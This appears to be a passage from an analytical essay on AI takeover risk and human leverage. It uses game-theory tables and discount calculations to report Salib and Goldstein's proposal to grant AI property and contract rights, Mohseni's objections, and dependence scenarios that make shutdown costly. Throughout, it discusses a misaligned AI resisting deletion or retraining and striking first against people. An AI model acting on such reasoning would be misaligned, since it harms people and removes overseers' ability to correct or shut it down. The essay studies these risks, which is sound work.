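Hendrycks and colleagues, like Duvenaud, thought that competition would eventually remove people from most decisions, in armies as well as in companies. Involving a person in a military decision takes time. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that some military uses of automation may leave less time to verify information and make political judgements. A general who waits for a person to confirm an attack may lose to one who doesn't. If both sides agreed to wait, neither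 would be at a disadvantage, but each would have to trust that the other was waiting.

### Giving AI the right to trade

The proposals discussed so far would withhold something from AI or its owners. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, instead proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. Companies already have these rights. The aim is for AI systems to have more to gain from dealing with people than from fighting them. The paper mainly addresses AI of roughly human ability whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

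At present such an AI is its owner's property. The owner can delete or retrain it, and has a reason to do so if another system would serve them better. An AI that wants to achieve its goal therefore has a reason to resist. It also has a reason to disable people in general, because courts, police and perhaps the army would take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein modeled this as a game that the two sides play once. Each side either attacks, trying to disable the other permanently, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals.

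| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI ignores people** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If people ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So it attacks regardless of what it expects people to do, and people reason the same way. Both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The figures are invented, and only their order matters. The result depends crucially on the assumption that each side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by leaving it in peace. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, and if both sides gained more from peace than from a surprise attack, peace could last without any new rights.

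They rejected some simpler remedies. Threatening to punish a violent AI adds little if it already expects to be deleted. A contract not to fight is useless, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. A right not to be deleted could work in some versions of the game, but whatever it gives the AI comes out of what people would otherwise get. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would have to leave the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, so they would get less than 2,999. They would do better to ignore the AI and get 3,000, but then it would attack.

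Trade avoids this problem because it benefits both sides. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading until one attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

This calculation treats an exchange in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that if the parties valued the future less, they would generally just need more exchanges. But beyond a certain point no number is enough. If each side values the next exchange at 99.9 per cent of the present one, all the exchanges it will ever make are worth

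3 / (1 − 0.999) = 3,000

in total, so it would rather attack. To make trade worth more than 5,000, it has to value the next exchange at more than 99.94 per cent of this one. With one exchange a day, that only rules out an AI that discounts the future by more than about 20 per cent a year. With one a month, the limit is below 1 per cent a year.

The chance that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. If there is a one in a thousand chance after each exchange that the AI will no longer need people, its expected earnings from trade are again 3,000. Salib and Goldstein also require that trade have no fixed end, because a party that knows an exchange is the last has no future trade to lose by attacking.

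Even when trade is worth more than 5,000, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking than by being caught unprepared. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that legal rights would help by showing the AI that people intend to trade. They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are encouraging, but in both cases the groups could also hurt each other, and neither group was about to stop needing the other.

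Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep trade between AI and people worthwhile long after AI is better than people at everything. For example, an AI might pay people to maintain its servers. Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AI systems so powerful that they "may simply not need anything from humans" and would run no risk by attacking people. Like Smith, they make another for an AI that is short of energy or something else people use.

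They also argue that war is wasteful, so both sides should prefer a peaceful division. This is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If the AI had a 95 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 2 per cent of resources, it could expect about 93 per cent of the original total from fighting, so it would prefer peace only if people accepted less than 7 per cent.

Mohseni replies that rights can sustain trade only while trade is worth more to the AI than taking what it wants, and that the gains from trade disappear as the AI stops needing people. In Salib and Goldstein's game, an AI that gained 0.3 from each exchange would need 16,667 of them to do better than by attacking. If it gained nothing, no number would be enough. Laws that still restrained such an AI would protect people, but people would then be relying on an AI's values, because either another AI would have to enforce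 the laws or developers would have to build obedience into the AI.

Salib and Goldstein agree that these rights will do little good if people run out of useful things to offer, so the disagreement is mainly about when that will happen. Their proposal could make it happen sooner, because an AI that can own property can buy robots to maintain its servers and then stop hiring people. They suggest that the law should recognise an AI's property only if the AI does not use its wealth to become more dangerous to people. This rule might not cover maintenance robots, since they aren't weapons, but an AI that bought enough of them would no longer have a reason to trade with people.

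### When people need AI

All four proposals concern what AI loses without people. People's leverage also depends on what they would lose by withdrawing. The more they rely on AI, the more they would lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how people could come to depend on AI. In their scenario, AI starts with emails and office work, then runs projects, departments and supply chains. It speeds up business so much that companies need more AI just to keep up, while people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Switching AI off would eventually be like switching off the power grid, which is possible but far too disruptive. AI would be protected from shutdown without having to resist or threaten anyone. This is a forecast of where competition could lead, and hospitals and banks may still be a long way from that point.

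Dependence of this kind can also link services that used to be separate, such as electricity, finance and health care, if they come to rely on the same AI components. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways that several services could then fail. A shared weakness could stop them all at once, or the failure of one service could bring down others that need it, as when a power cut closes a hospital. Deliberately switching off a widely used model would be much like the first. A government might be willing to do without AI in its tax offices for a month, but not if switching it off also closed the hospitals.

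They stress that handing work over to AI does not in itself mean people have lost control. People may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They list measures that can make an economy more resilient, including spare capacity, a variety of systems and reliable fallbacks. Variety also reduces dependence on any one AI, because a hospital, for example, can switch to a different one.

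Fallbacks are expensive to maintain, however. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients a day without AI and 110 when it first adopts it. Losing the AI then would mean treating 10 fewer patients a day. Over the years the hospital reorganises around the AI and lets some of its staff go. It now treats 200 patients a day but could treat only 60 without AI, so losing the AI would mean treating 140 fewer. The hospital could reduce that loss by paying to keep extra staff and having them practise working without AI.

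| | Patients a day with AI | Patients a day without AI | Lost if the AI is withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **On adopting AI** | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| **Years later, no fallback** | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| **Years later, with fallback** | 185 | 120 | 65 |

The fallback more than halves the harm from withdrawal, but the hospital treats 15 fewer patients a day for as long as the AI works. Judged by the number of patients treated, the fallback is worthwhile only if the AI is unavailable more than a fifth of the time. In practice hospitals would prepare for rarer failures, because turning away 140 people in one day could be disastrous. But no hospital has much reason to consider the wider benefit, which is that the public could tolerate having the AI switched off. Governments would probably have to pay for fallbacks or require them, as many do with emergency generators.

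A good fallback makes it easier for people to switch off an AI permanently, which Salib and Goldstein count as an attack. In their game, an AI that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first, so they would rather make people less inclined to attack. Their approach conflicts with Mohseni's advice to preserve people's ability to make AI worse off. People could reduce this conflict by using fallbacks to suspend a faulty system while engineers repair it, then putting it back to work. An AI would have less to fear from this than from deletion, but it would still have some reason to fear a repair that changed its goals.
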